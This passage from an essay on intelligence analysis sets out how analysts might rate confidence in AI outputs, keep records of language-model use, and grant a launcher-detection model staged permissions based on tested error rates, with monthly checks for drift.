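The rating would also affect both the probability term and the analytic confidence statement. An analyst might count a detector's weakness twice, by changing "likely" to "realistic possibility" and also lowering her confidence. If three judgments in an assessment rest on the same detector, three separate ratings won't show the minister that all three judgments could fail together.

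A rating would lose less information if it applied to a specific claim. For example, the analyst could report high confidence that the marked vehicles are launchers and low confidence that the unmarked area contains none. This adds only a few words, and the minister could use it without understanding error rates.

### Training analysts and keeping records

*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argues that every analyst should learn to answer three sets of questions about an AI tool:

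- What kinds of question can the tool address, and does the decision-maker need an answer to one of them?
- Was the training data sound, and does it resemble the data the tool is working on now?
- What does the output represent, such as a description, an estimate or a cause, and what are its limits?

An analyst judging whether a brigade will attack could use these questions to see that even an accurate count of its launchers does not establish whether it will.

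The essay warns analysts not to leave such questions to specialists, who may have commercial or professional reasons to make a tool seem impressive. Accreditation by an agency that runs the tool calls for caution for the same reason. But an analyst cannot work out a detector's error rate from general principles, so she still needs someone to test it and give her the results.

The essay recommends that when a tool speeds up work people could do themselves, analysts compare some of its output with work done by hand. This requires people who can still do the work. According to SpaceWatch.Global, John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked at a geospatial conference in May 2026 how junior analysts would become senior ones if AI reduced the number of junior posts. Regular manual checks could give junior analysts practice and measure the tool's errors.

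Analysts need more training for findings that nobody could produce by hand, but the essay offers no evidence on how well such training would work. NGA now wants job applicants to have some AI proficiency and is training its current staff, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). Proficiency may not make people more cautious, though. In the experiment with the grammar, travel and photograph tasks, people with higher AI literacy initially expected the assistant to be more accurate.

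Written judgments also need good records, because a language model can affect which explanations an analyst considers before she writes anything. An intelligence service could require her to mark the passages a model drafted and to keep her prompts. A reviewer might then see from the prompts that she asked why a ministry would delay a vote before establishing whether it would do so. The marked passages alone would not reveal this, especially if she had rewritten the model's answer in her own words.

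Rules can also protect dissent. If five analysts consult the same model and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may look like independent support when it only repeats the model's conclusion. A service could ask a colleague who has not seen the model's draft to argue for another explanation.

When a judgment turns out to be wrong, these records can help investigators work out whether the error began with the model, the prompt or the analyst. The service should also audit some judgments at random, because known failures are a biased sample.

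### A staged scheme for a launcher detector

A practical rule must state what an analyst may do with a finding at each level of tested performance. In the invented scheme below, a unit grants permission separately for each terrain and sensor, and every new detector starts in the first row.

| Permitted use | What the analyst may do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| As a lead only | Use an alert to decide where to look, and report a launcher only after confirming it in the image | Checking alerts finds more launchers per hour than searching without the detector |
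| With corroboration | Report an alert that an independent source supports | No more than 46 of 300 randomly chosen alerts are wrong |
| Alone, in low-stakes reports | Report an alert without opening the image, and label it as unchecked | No more than 19 of 600 randomly chosen alerts are wrong, and the detector finds at least 90% of launchers at known positions, including some under netting |

The test for leads is easy to pass. In the region with 10,000 vehicles, the detector gave 590 alerts, of which 95 were correct. At a minute each, an analyst could check the alerts in about ten hours, compared with about 167 hours for all the vehicles. However, she is not allowed to report an area as empty just because the detector marked nothing there.

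The limit of 46 errors allows for chance, so a detector that meets it is very probably right more than 80% of the time, provided that the alerts come from separate images. That accuracy may be enough when another source agrees. If a radio intercept is ten times as likely when a launcher is present as when it is not, it raises the probability of a launcher from 80% to about 98%. But an enemy who builds a decoy launcher may also send fake radio messages, so the unit should check a sample of cases in which both sources agreed.

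A detector that passes the strictest test is very probably right more than 95% of the time. The analyst may rely on its findings alone in, for example, a weekly survey of vehicle parks, where one wrong count does little harm. The label has to forbid using them to choose targets, because an unchecked finding from a routine survey could otherwise end up on a target list months later. The test includes camouflage netting because opponents adapt. At the scheme's launch, Whitworth warned that clever adversaries would confound both training data and models, according to SpaceNews.

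The detector that is right 95% of the time over desert would make about 30 mistakes in 600 alerts, so analysts could normally use it only with corroboration. Over snowy woodland, where it is right 60% of the time, they could use it only for leads.

After an update, the detector goes back to providing only leads until the unit has retested it. For a small change, the unit can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 vehicles and establish the correct label only for those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 40 vehicles, and the new version is right about 30 and the old version about 10. The new version then gets 20 more vehicles right, a gain of two percentage points. The unit can also combine those 40 results with the old version's record to work out whether the share of correct alerts has changed. After a complete retraining, the unit should repeat the full test.

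Performance can also fall without an update. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as the data they received became less like their training data. The unit therefore checks 50 random alerts every month from any detector it allows analysts to use alone. If five or more are wrong, the detector goes back to providing leads while the unit investigates. A detector that is still wrong only 3% of the time would fail this check by chance about once in 60 months. If its error rate had risen to 15%, each monthly check would catch the change almost nine times in ten.

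Some events should trigger withdrawal at once, such as a new sensor, a lower score threshold or signs that the enemy has learned to fool the detector. Operators should also be able to suspend a detector themselves. Via Satellite (2024) reports that operators using the Maven Smart System disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. The monthly check is meant to catch drops in accuracy that operators miss.

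### Slow approval and misplaced confidence

Critics can object that formal approval is too slow for a war. When Maven's algorithms did badly in Ukraine, companies retrained them overnight. A 90-day accreditation of each version would have ended long after a newer one had replaced it. Whitworth promised to make NGA's process "swift and repeatable", unlike the onerous authorisation that government software often needs before use.

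The staged scheme avoids much of this delay, because analysts could use a retrained model for leads the next morning. They would have to wait only for permission to report its findings without checking them. That wait can still be a serious problem if a unit has thousands of alerts and few analysts. A commander might reasonably accept unchecked findings in an emergency, but the rules should require him to record the decision and set an expiry date for it.

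Approval can also make people complacent, as the 90% accuracy figure reportedly did for the officers who used Lavender. An accreditation certificate could have the same effect, particularly on decision-makers who never see the test results.

The best protection is to keep measuring errors after a detector is approved, including errors by the analysts who check its detections. Supervisors could mix 50 detections they know are wrong into an analyst's ordinary work. If she accepts 20 of them, the unit cannot count on her to catch the detector's mistakes, however careful she believes she is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she may learn to recognise them without getting better at catching real errors.

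All these checks depend on learning the truth fairly soon, which is often possible for vehicles but rarely for a foreign government's intentions. Under the same rules, analysts might never be allowed to use a language model's judgments about intentions as more than leads.
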